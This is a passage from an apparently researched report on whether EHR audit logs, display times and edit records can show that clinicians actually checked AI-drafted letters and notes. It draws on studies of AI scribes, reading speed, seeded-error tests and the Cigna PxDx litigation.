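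In a little over 14 months, 30 clinicians entered the genetics section of the record for 31 of the 1,071 participants. Only 13 of the clinicians opened a result, and they did so for about 1% of participants. The figure would have been much higher if the researchers had counted every user. Of the 179 log files that showed someone entering a participant's genetics section, 145 came from the study's own team or from non-clinicians, such as IT employees and administrators. In 20 of the remaining 34 sessions, the clinician left without opening a document.

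This is strong evidence that clinicians rarely opened the results in the EHR, but weaker evidence that they did not know them. The programme had posted a letter and a copy of the laboratory report to the 1,021 people with negative results, and had invited the 50 with positive results to a counselling session. Any of them could have told their own doctor the result, and the log would not have recorded the conversation.

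An AI draft can be simpler to check than a patient's history, which may be in a dozen places. If an AI scribe writes the wrong drug name in a draft letter, that sentence exists only in the draft until somebody copies or sends it. If only one screen displays the draft, and every display is logged, a signature with no earlier log entry is strong evidence that the consultant signed without reading, unless they used a printed copy or a colleague's screen. The investigator should also check whether the signing page displays the letter, because the consultant could have read it there without opening it separately.

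A hospital can test its coverage in advance with the simulated-patient method. A clinician would open a test draft from the inbox, the chart, the phone app and the signing page, and a data manager would check that each route left a row in the access log. The investigator also needs to search a long enough period, because a search limited to the ten minutes before the signature would miss a consultant who read the draft the evening before. That earlier opening would count only if the scribe did not change the text between then and the signature.

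### Recording which statement a clinician checked

A record that a clinician opened a document is only weak evidence that they saw a particular wrong word in it. Some systems already record more detail. *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes* (2023) describes an emergency department log that periodically saves what clinicians read and write. Over two months it captured 48,192 versions of notes from 6,514 visits. By comparing consecutive versions, the researchers could see what a clinician had added and which earlier notes the clinician had opened in between. If a drug name appeared in the text just after the clinician had opened the medication history, the log would suggest that the name came from there.

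With AI text, the software can also link each statement to its source, but many tools link only to documents. The assistant in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, for example, provides a list of consulted sources with every answer. A click on that list would show which document the clinician opened, but not which statement they wanted to check.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a finer design, in which clicking any sentence of an AI summary opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it. Forty-six clinicians and medical students tried the tool on invented patient charts and rated its usability at 86 out of 100 on average. They liked being able to check the statements that mattered without searching through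 a long note. Two of the three authors work for a company, Abstractive Health. The ratings measure how easy the tool was to use and don't establish that it helped anyone catch mistakes.

A log of those clicks could show that at 16:52 the consultant clicked on the sentence in the letter that named the drug, and that the software displayed the matching line of the transcript. That would be much better evidence of a check than a row for the whole letter. If the log also kept the sentence and the source passage as the consultant saw them, it would show whether the correct name had been on the screen.

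The link can be wrong, however. The software scores how similar two sentences are in meaning and treats a score of 0.70 or more as verified. Parambath and colleagues set that threshold by having clinicians judge the matches rather than by formal validation. Two sentences that differ only in a similar-sounding drug name would probably score well above it, so a log that kept only the word "verified" could record the scribe's mistake as confirmed. A careful reader who clicked through might still notice the difference.

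*Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often physicians would use such links. The researchers logged 29 physicians as each reviewed the same three complex patients, whose notes ran from 997 to 3,050 pages. The tool linked summaries, written mainly by a physician rather than by AI, to the source notes. The physicians clicked 252 links in 87 reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average fell from 5.8 for the first patient to 2.0 for the second and 0.9 for the third, who had the most pages. Everyone saw the patients in the same order in one session, so fatigue, growing familiarity with the tool and differences between the patients could all have contributed to the decline.

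The physicians also opened an average of 8.3 notes per review directly from a list, so a log of link clicks alone would have missed most of their reading in the original record. They clicked so few links in a typical review that a missing click on the drug name would be weak evidence against the consultant, who had been in the room and may have remembered the prescription. A missing click would be stronger evidence if the hospital had required clinicians to open the source of every drug name before signing, although some would probably learn to click without looking.

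## Can time on screen show that the material was read?

If the consultant did open the draft letter, the investigator will want to know how long it stayed on the screen. Two seconds would suggest a glance before signing, while two minutes would have been long enough for a real check. An ordinary audit log doesn't record this duration. It lists when the user did something, and an analyst has to decide how much of the time between actions to count.

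### How analysts turn events into seconds

Analysts usually add up the gaps between events, leaving out any longer than a chosen limit, the inactivity threshold. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, for example, drops every gap of more than five minutes. The analyst assumes that the clinician worked through the shorter gaps and stopped during the longer ones.

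Suppose the consultant opens the draft at 0 seconds, the log records events at 4, 40 and 44 seconds, and the consultant signs at 200 seconds. The gaps are 4, 36, 4 and 156 seconds.

| Gaps the analyst counts | Sum | Time on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 4 + 4 | 8 seconds |
| Under 45 seconds | 4 + 36 + 4 | 44 seconds |
| Under 5 minutes | 4 + 36 + 4 + 156 | 200 seconds |

The longest answer is 25 times the shortest, although both come from the same events. Most of the difference comes from the 156-second pause before the signature. The consultant may have spent it reading the letter line by line or talking on the phone, and the analyst cannot use a threshold to tell which. An investigator who receives a figure of "8 seconds" should therefore ask for the events behind it.

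With so few events, the result also changes in jumps as the threshold rises. In this example, thresholds of 45, 60 and 90 seconds all give 44 seconds, and a threshold of three minutes gives 200 seconds. These effects may partly cancel out over a month of work, but the result for a single letter can depend on whether one pause falls just above or just below the threshold.

Some researchers instead divide clock time into blocks and count the full length of every block that contains an event. One-minute blocks would give the consultant two minutes, because the events fall in the first and fourth minutes. A five-minute block would give five minutes, longer than the whole session.

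### Thresholds in use

Some of the studies reviewed in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* took their figures from an EHR vendor, and those that explained the figures relied on one of two rules. Epic treats a gap of five seconds or more as inactivity. Cerner counts time between actions less than 45 seconds apart, and also counts a minute as active if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Researchers who built their own measures chose thresholds between 30 seconds and five minutes.

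Epic's five-second limit is less strict for reading than it looks, because Epic applies it to a more detailed stream of events than the audit log. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, which covers 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations, describes Epic's measure as counting any mouse activity or keystroke. Time therefore keeps counting while a physician scrolls or moves the mouse during reading, even if those movements add no rows to the audit log. It stops counting when a physician reads for more than five seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard.

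*Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data* (Magon, Helkey and colleagues, 2023) used 53.7 million log events from 242 primary care physicians in California over six months to find the thresholds that brought log-based times closest to Epic's own figures. The best threshold was 90 seconds for work in the Visit Navigator, one of Epic's screens, and 360 seconds for "pajama time", Epic's name for work on evenings and weekends. A five-second rule applied to mouse movements can therefore give about the same total as a rule of several minutes applied to log rows.

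The study provides factors for converting one measure into the other, which helps researchers compare workloads. An investigator can't use those factors to work out how long the consultant looked at one letter, because they come from monthly figures and the best threshold varied fourfold with the kind of work. A match with Epic's figure also doesn't establish that the figure is right. Magon and colleagues warn that vendor measures may underestimate the time physicians spend.

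Published figures often lack the information readers need to interpret them. Of 58 studies in the review that reported active EHR time, only 34 explained how they defined it or cited a source that did. Among the studies that created their own measures of EHR time, the reviewers found only three pairs that used the same definition and divided the total by the same unit, such as days or patients. If one hospital reports an average of 20 seconds per AI draft and another reports 60, the second may only have a more generous threshold for what counts as active time.

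### Why silent reading goes missing

According to seventeen studies in the review, log-based measures may underestimate EHR use, for example because people read without clicking or typing. According to six, they may overestimate it. A moderate undercount may not matter much in research on workload, as long as it affects everyone about equally. It matters more in an investigation of oversight, because reading is the activity in question, and reading time is most likely to go uncounted when a clinician sits still and concentrates.

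A time measure designed for another purpose can miss most of the reading. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a trial of an AI documentation tool, measured how long clinicians spent actively editing text, from the click into the text editor to the last keystroke. This was sensible for measuring documentation work, because it kept phone calls and conversations with patients out of the total. But if a clinician corrected the first line and then read the rest of the page without typing, the measure would leave out nearly all of the reading time. A hospital that reused it as evidence of review would penalise clinicians whose drafts needed few corrections.

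Some screens are missing from the timing data. Emergency physicians use a trackboard, an overview on which they follow test results and the progress of several patients. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, a commentary, notes that the activity log cannot be used to estimate time on the trackboard, although earlier work found that it was the second-largest use of EHR time during a shift. If a hospital displayed AI summaries there, the recorded review time would not include the time physicians spent reading them.

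### Comparing logged time with observed time

Eight studies in the review validated their measures, but only three of them checked time spent in the EHR. Two compared the logged time with clinicians' own reports of their hours, and one compared it with screen recordings. Cerner had reportedly tested its measures by observing 337 clinicians at five health systems, but nobody had published the results when the review appeared in 2022.

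Screen recordings are a much better check on logged time than memory. In June and July 2020, researchers at a 36-bed children's intensive care unit at Stanford compared recordings of clinicians' EHR sessions with the audit log. Logged time correlated at 0.98 with total EHR time in the recordings and at 0.95 with active use. Each logged minute corresponded to about 0.95 minutes of total observed time and 0.75 minutes of active use.

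The correlations show that clinicians with more logged time did use the EHR more. They don't by themselves show that the durations were accurate, since a log that doubled every duration would still correlate perfectly with the true times. The ratios are a better check on accuracy, and they suggest that the log measured total time well and that about a quarter of that time involved no active use.

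This is good evidence for using audit logs to measure how much EHR work clinicians do, but much weaker evidence for using them to measure time spent on a single document. An error of ten seconds hardly affects a total of several hours, but it could change the conclusion about whether the consultant had time to read the letter. A recording also shows only the screen, so a page that stays still for a minute looks the same whether the clinician is reading it or has turned to speak to a child's parents.

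Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, instead put observers in the clinic to time 101 visits to nine primary care physicians in northern California. The times derived from the log differed from the observers' times by less than 0.8 minutes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from new visits, because the researchers used the same visits to improve their method. When the log and an observer disagreed widely, the researchers reviewed the visit by hand, picked the logged event closest to the observed time and updated the algorithm. An error of 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds, is small for a whole clinic visit but could be longer than the consultant spent on the letter.

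Yan and colleagues also had to account for "black holes", their term for steps in a visit that leave no trace in the log. For example, a physician may enter the room and talk to the patient for several minutes before logging in. The researchers filled each black hole with a random duration drawn from those their observers had recorded. This can produce reliable averages over thousands of visits, but the value for any one visit is a guess. If a hospital offers a duration as evidence about a particular letter, the investigator should check that no part of it was estimated in a similar way.

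Not all more recent work has compared the two methods. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, observers timed computer use in person throughout each shift, but the researchers used the event log only for work after the shift ended. They therefore had no period in which to compare the log with what an observer saw.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring reading. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, used an eye tracker to measure how long ten hospitalists, physicians who treat patients in hospital, spent on each section of three electronic notes. Earlier studies had found that physicians prefer to read the writer's impression and plan, and the team wanted to know how much attention the rest of a note receives. An audit log cannot show this, because it records a minute on the letter the same way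 wherever the consultant was looking. If the wrong drug name was in a medication list that the consultant skipped, even an accurate total time would be misleading. An experiment that used an eye tracker and an audit log on the same readers would show how much of the displayed time was spent reading.

### How long does it take to read a letter?

Time on screen means little without the length of the text. In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of reading speed and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. A 400-word letter takes about 101 seconds to read at the average speed, 80 seconds at 300 words a minute, and 137 seconds at 175.

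A proper review may take less than 101 seconds. The consultant was in the room and knew what the letter ought to contain, and the letter may include standard paragraphs that the consultant has seen hundreds of times and can safely skip. A review may also take longer, because checking a drug name against the transcript adds time and these speeds are for ordinary comprehension rather than searching for mistakes.

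Reading speed is more useful for ruling out a full reading than for confirming one. If the draft was on the screen for five seconds, the consultant would have had to read 4,800 words a minute to finish it, about twenty times the average. The investigator could safely conclude that the consultant did not read the whole draft during that display. At 40 seconds, a full reading is unlikely, but a selective check is quite possible. Above about 80 seconds, a full reading is possible, but the time alone doesn't establish that it happened.

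In the Massachusetts study, when physicians did not go on to the patient's chart, the medication alert stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds, which is enough to read about 60 words at the average speed. That would be plenty for a two-line alert, but if the alert had been a page long, most of these physicians would have read only part of it.

To make this calculation later, a hospital needs the word count of the version on the screen and the length of every display of that version. Someone may have read it carefully the evening before and then opened it for only three seconds to sign it, and both displays should count.

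### Why short times are more informative than long ones

A reviewer needs time to read the material, but may also leave it on screen without reading it. A very short display therefore tends to be better evidence against a review than a long display is for one.

Suppose consultants signed 200 drafts but reviewed only 100 of them. Suppose also that 95% of the reviewed drafts were on screen for more than 30 seconds, and that 40% of the unreviewed drafts were too, because consultants took phone calls or saw the next patient with a draft still open.

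| | More than 30 seconds | 30 seconds or less |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 95 | 5 |
| Not reviewed | 40 | 60 |
| Probability of a review | 95 of 135, or 70% | 5 of 65, or 8% |

Before looking at the display time, the investigator would put the chance that a consultant had reviewed a draft at 50%. A long display raises that only to about 70%, while a short display lowers it to about 8%. The short display is stronger evidence because few real reviews are that quick, whereas long displays are common whether or not the draft was reviewed.

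The result also depends on how often consultants review drafts. If they had reviewed 180 of the 200, the same percentages would give 9 short displays with a review and 12 without. The chance that a consultant had reviewed the draft despite a short display would then be 43%, which is too high to justify disciplining someone. If they had reviewed only 20, a long display would raise the probability of a review to just 21%. To interpret its display times, a hospital therefore needs an independent estimate of how often its staff review drafts.

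A strict inactivity threshold can make short times much weaker evidence that no review took place. Suppose the log drops long pauses, so that only 60% of real reviews and 20% of non-reviews register as more than 30 seconds. With 100 drafts in each group, as in the original case, 40 real reviews and 80 non-reviews would look short. The probability that a draft with a short time was reviewed would be 33% instead of 8%. An investigator who wants to rely on short times should therefore use the full period from opening to closing or signing, and consider the pauses separately. That period can still overstate reading time, but it includes time spent reading without touching the keyboard or mouse.

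A run of short display times is usually better evidence than a single one that a reviewer is not reading the drafts, since anyone can have an unusual day or a very simple letter. But one person's times are not independent. A consultant who reads every draft on paper will have a short display time for each, so a hundred of them would be no more incriminating than ten. Reviewers who know that 30 seconds counts as a review can also leave a draft open that long without reading it.

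### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The American health insurer Cigna is in court over a process its doctors used to deny payment requests. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is enough time to read about five words of a file at average speed.

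The process, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the two don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signs off. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors approved the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

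The average came from internal spreadsheets that, according to ProPublica, tracked how fast the doctors worked. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard, and one spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each had handled. Neither article specifies which events started and stopped the clock. If doctors submitted claims in batches, the figure may be the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it. An average of 1.2 seconds would then mean about one minute for a batch of 50, and the log might contain no times for individual claims.

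Even without those details, the average limits how much careful review could have taken place. It implies about 100 hours of work for 300,000 denials. Spending 30 seconds on each of just 4% of the claims would have used up all of that time. So if the figure is right, at least 96% of the claims got less than 30 seconds, however the doctors divided their time.

In a later article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' organisation, ProPublica reported that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to approve care in advance. That is 200 times the PxDx average, and a former employee recalled medical directors complaining that four minutes was too short to do a good job. The tasks differ, since prior authorisation often concerns expensive treatment and PxDx deals with cheap tests, but the comparison suggests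 that Cigna did not expect its doctors to examine PxDx claims in the same way.

Cigna disputes the reporting and describes PxDx as simple code-matching, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, that covers about 50 low-cost procedures and applies only after treatment. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process and that medical directors review those with mismatched codes. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, doctors review these claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time. Cigna's public explanation gives no alternative figure for the time per claim. After the first article appeared, the company sent ProPublica four examples of what it considered misleading, and none concerned the 1.2-second figure.

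The code-matching explanation could account for the speed. If a claim depends only on whether a diagnosis code is on a list, the software has already checked that and the doctor has almost nothing to read. But then the doctor's individual review seems to add little. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. His statement is more direct evidence than the average time, because it concerns what the doctors did and not just how quickly they did it.

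Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the company's request to throw out the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd held that reading the plans to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with their plain language. He let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty (Cigna's duty to act in the interests of plan members) go ahead, along with some claims under California's unfair competition law.

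The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim was an allegation, and the ruling did not establish it as fact. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The judge's reasoning depended on who had made the decision, not on a particular number of seconds, so a doctor who looked at a batch for ten minutes and then approved whatever result the software gave could face the same objection.

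Drozd dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed them to try again (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx itself, after a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a special letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letter existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict the statement, and the court accepted that PxDx had not handled their claims. A log showing which process handled each claim would have let them check.

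In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second allegation, but only in general terms and without giving a different figure.

The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) set a jury trial for 30 November 2027. In August 2026 the two sides asked, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), to extend the deadlines for a key deposition, class certification and other motions without moving the trial date. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. To test the 1.2-second figure, the patients' lawyers would need records showing when each doctor opened and submitted each batch, and whether the doctor opened any individual claim in between.

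## Do edits and approvals of AI drafts show that someone checked them?

An edit is stronger evidence of review than a long time on screen, because someone had to get to the passage to change it. If the scribe's draft named one drug and the signed letter named another, the investigator would know that someone using the consultant's account had changed that line. A signature is much weaker evidence, because a clinician can sign a text without reading it.

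### What the first draft adds

A hospital can log five things for each AI draft a clinician receives: the draft, the final text, the difference between them, the times at which the clinician opened, changed and signed it, and the signature. Only the difference can be added later, because software can compute it from the two texts.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The Myers algorithm, which looks for a short list of insertions and deletions that turns one text into another, found 1,804 changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Eight coders then read the changes in context. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders for them, and 27.3% involved medication. For example,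 one clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day).

The researchers could find these changes only because they had the first drafts. An investigator with only the signed letter couldn't tell whether the scribe or the consultant introduced the wrong drug name, or whether the consultant rewrote half the letter or signed it unchanged. California's rule on police reports avoids this problem by requiring agencies to keep the AI's first draft.

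Even with both texts, an investigator would miss any edits the clinician undid, as well as abandoned corrections like those in the London case. The two texts also don't show which version was right. Guo and colleagues had no audio of the visits, did not check whether the final notes were correct, and say they cannot determine why a clinician made a particular edit. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. The prescription in the EHR might settle which drug was correct for the consultant's letter, but the transcript may be the sole source for advice the consultant gave only aloud.

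### How much of a note do clinicians change?

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health tried an AI scribe, producing 7,545 notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) analysed the vendor's figures for how much of the text physicians had changed. Because of technical problems, they had figures for only 960 individual notes, about one in eight, and none for three of the seven specialties. A hospital that keeps the vendor's percentages but not the drafts cannot calculate the missing figures later.

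Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in these 960 notes, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

The vendor counted every added, substituted or deleted word and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. Applied to a 400-word draft letter, the formula gives these results:

| Change to the draft | Word edits | Words in final letter | Share changed |
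|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one wrong drug name | 1 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Add 20 words of greeting and thanks | 20 | 420 | 4.8% |
| Delete 100 words of repeated history | 100 | 300 | 33% |

The correction that would have protected the patient changes the percentage score least. Edits with a low score can therefore be important, and a clinician can get a high score without checking the facts.

Other measures have similar problems. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, which commonly measured edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) and message length. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used two scores based on the single words that the draft and the sent message share. Such scores ignore word order, so a physician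 who corrected "stop aspirin and continue warfarin" to "stop warfarin and continue aspirin" would appear to have changed nothing.

The UC Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no quality concerns in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with edit data. Family physicians reported problems in some of their drafts but changed a median of only 8.3% of the words. The specialists' numbers are small, and the rated notes may not be the ones with edit data, but some physicians seem to heavily rewrite drafts they consider free of errors.

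### Why a physician might leave a note unedited

An unedited note may be a good draft or an unread one, and the UC Davis totals fit either explanation. Physicians had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so good drafts could account for all of the 14.9% that nobody edited. But 19 of the 356 rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues do not report ratings and edits for the same notes, so a reader can't tell whether any of the 143 unedited notes contained such an error.

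If a hospital knows how often the scribe makes mistakes, it can sometimes calculate the minimum share of drafts that were signed with errors uncorrected. Suppose an independent check finds errors in 30% of drafts, and a physician whose drafts are typical signs 80% of them unchanged. Even if every draft the physician edited was faulty, that would account for only 20% of the drafts, so at least another 10% must have been signed with their errors uncorrected. The same calculation gives no minimum for UC Davis as a whole, because physicians there edited about 85% of the notes.

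A reliable error rate is hard to get. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, in which 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. Many of the failures involved allergies or medication. But AI models reviewed the notes, and the results varied widely by model. Under the same strict instruction, one family of models flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and another flagged 54.8%. A hospital could reach very different conclusions about its physicians depending on which figure it used to judge them.

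Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. This would be easy, and a sudden rise in unedited notes would be a good reason to look more closely, though the vendor could also have improved the scribe.

### Why clinicians edit

Clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons besides correcting mistakes. Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe in routine care (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026). Seventeen described edits to keep the record accurate, 25 described edits for billing, legal or evidentiary reasons, and 26 described edits to make notes more professional or quicker to read. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed.

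An edit made for legal reasons can also affect medical care. If a doctor changes "due to" to "likely due to", the next doctor may investigate further. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced wording in AI drafts, they introduced such hedges more often than they removed them. Those edits are good evidence that someone read the sentence and thought about its claim.

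An investigator can learn less about the physician's judgement from other edits. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians who reviewed notes and patient messages saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. Many of their edits to the AI's work only shortened or refined the text. Researchers in this experiment could ask the physicians for their reasons, but an investigator with only an ordinary edit log would have to guess why a sentence was shortened.

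Additions are particularly ambiguous evidence of checking. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that, across 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed edits from 30,000 patient encounters and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's inputs did not support. The clinician may, for example, have known about a new lab result or had a conversation that the scribe did not record. The percentage is approximate because the researchers used language models to sort the edits. Several of them work for Abridge, which sells AI scribes.

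A doctor who adds a lab result to an AI-drafted note supplies information the AI could not have had. That is useful oversight, but the doctor can type the result at the end of the note without reading any of the AI's draft.

### Does editing time help?

Hospitals have timed clinicians' work on AI drafts since the first inbox pilots. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians at Stanford used 20% of drafts on average, with no significant change in the time they spent. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that reading time rose by 21.8% at UC San Diego.

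The San Diego system also added a default sentence that would mislead an investigator, stating that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. In one published example, the AI's draft contained this sentence before anyone had edited it, so its presence in a sent message would show only that the doctor had not deleted it.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used audit logs to time 919 replies by clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. The clinicians could start from an AI draft or a blank page, and the researchers compared the sent message with the draft in both cases. They could do this for replies started from a blank page only because they had kept the unused drafts.

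| Type of reply | Median time from last view of the message to starting a reply | Median time from starting to sending |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the draft, at least 10% match with it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Started with the draft, under 10% match | 54 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Started blank | 34 seconds | 88 seconds |

Heavy and light users of the draft took almost the same time before starting, so an investigator couldn't use that interval to work out who had relied on the AI. "Heavy" use meant a match of only 10% or more. Replies that used the draft took about 20 seconds longer to start than those begun from blank. The drafts were roughly 50 words long, which takes about 13 seconds to read at average speed, so the extra time is consistent with clinicians reading the draft before they chose it. But they decided for themselves when to use one, and may have done so for messages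 that needed more thought anyway.

Editing times for longer notes are also hard to interpret. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without an AI scribe, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 minutes without. The difference was not statistically significant, although clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe.

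This could mean that clinicians used the time they saved on typing to check the AI's text, but they could also have used it to reorganise the note or add material. Timing started with the first keystroke or cursor placement after the initial draft, so it missed any reading before that. It also left out idle periods of more than 60 seconds. For notes without AI, it excluded the time spent composing the first version, so the two figures can't be used to compare the total work of producing a note.

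The researchers also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, because they considered the value implausible. That is reasonable in a workload study, where a zero may be a recording fault. Auditors checking oversight should examine these notes first, because a clinician who signed a draft without editing it could produce the same value.

Careful editing can also take a lot of time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research suggesting that errors and unnecessary details in drafted replies may make them slower to edit than to write from scratch. A physician with a full inbox then has a reason to edit less than the draft needs.

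### A test with known errors

In most of these studies, the researchers could not tell how many errors the clinicians had missed, because nobody knew in advance which drafts were wrong. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test in which the researchers did know. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there.

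Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty draft unedited.

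These figures imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but still sent the error, since at least 13 missed it and no more than nine sent the draft unedited. Between 11 and 13 physicians edited each faulty draft, and no more than seven corrected the error, so more than a third of the edited messages still contained it. An auditor who counted every edited message as checked would have passed these messages too.

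In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a better tool could make the remaining errors harder to catch, and a reviewer's confidence would be poor evidence that the review worked.

The test was a simulation with fictitious replies, so the physicians didn't know the patients and their mistakes couldn't harm anyone. Either of these could have made them miss more errors than they would in their own clinics. With 20 participants, each physician accounts for five percentage points, and four errors can't represent all the mistakes an AI might make. The physicians all worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing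 a reply themselves. The percentages would probably differ at other hospitals, but the test shows that an edited message can still contain a serious error. Hospitals could also use seeded errors in routine audits.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis message. The AI gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and its main fault was leaving out a dangerous possibility. A misspelled drug name is visible on the screen, but to notice this omission, the physician had to think of the diagnosis independently.

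Omissions are also common. In the UC Davis pilot, they were the most frequent error, affecting 18% of rated drafts, compared with 11.5% for invented information. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, usually several hours after the visit, so the true share may be higher. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians wrote comments on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. They mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. One summary left out the fact that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the AI had summarised.

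O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI scribes were less likely than clinicians to leave information out, but more likely to include irrelevant or invented details. Omissions are still a problem for oversight because a reviewer who reads every sentence of a draft may miss what isn't there.

Edit measures have the same limitation. If the reviewer overlooks an omission, the draft and the final text match at that point, just as they would if nothing were missing. If the reviewer catches it, the comparison shows inserted words. One clinician in the Irvine interviews described adding "pertinent negatives" that the AI had failed to capture, such as symptoms the patient had denied. In an edit log, these additions look the same as information that reached the clinician after the visit.

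An investigator could tell the two apart by checking the inserted text against the transcript. If the patient said it during the visit, the scribe left it out and the clinician noticed. If the hospital has deleted the recording and the transcript, the investigator has to rely on the clinician's memory.

### What an edit proves

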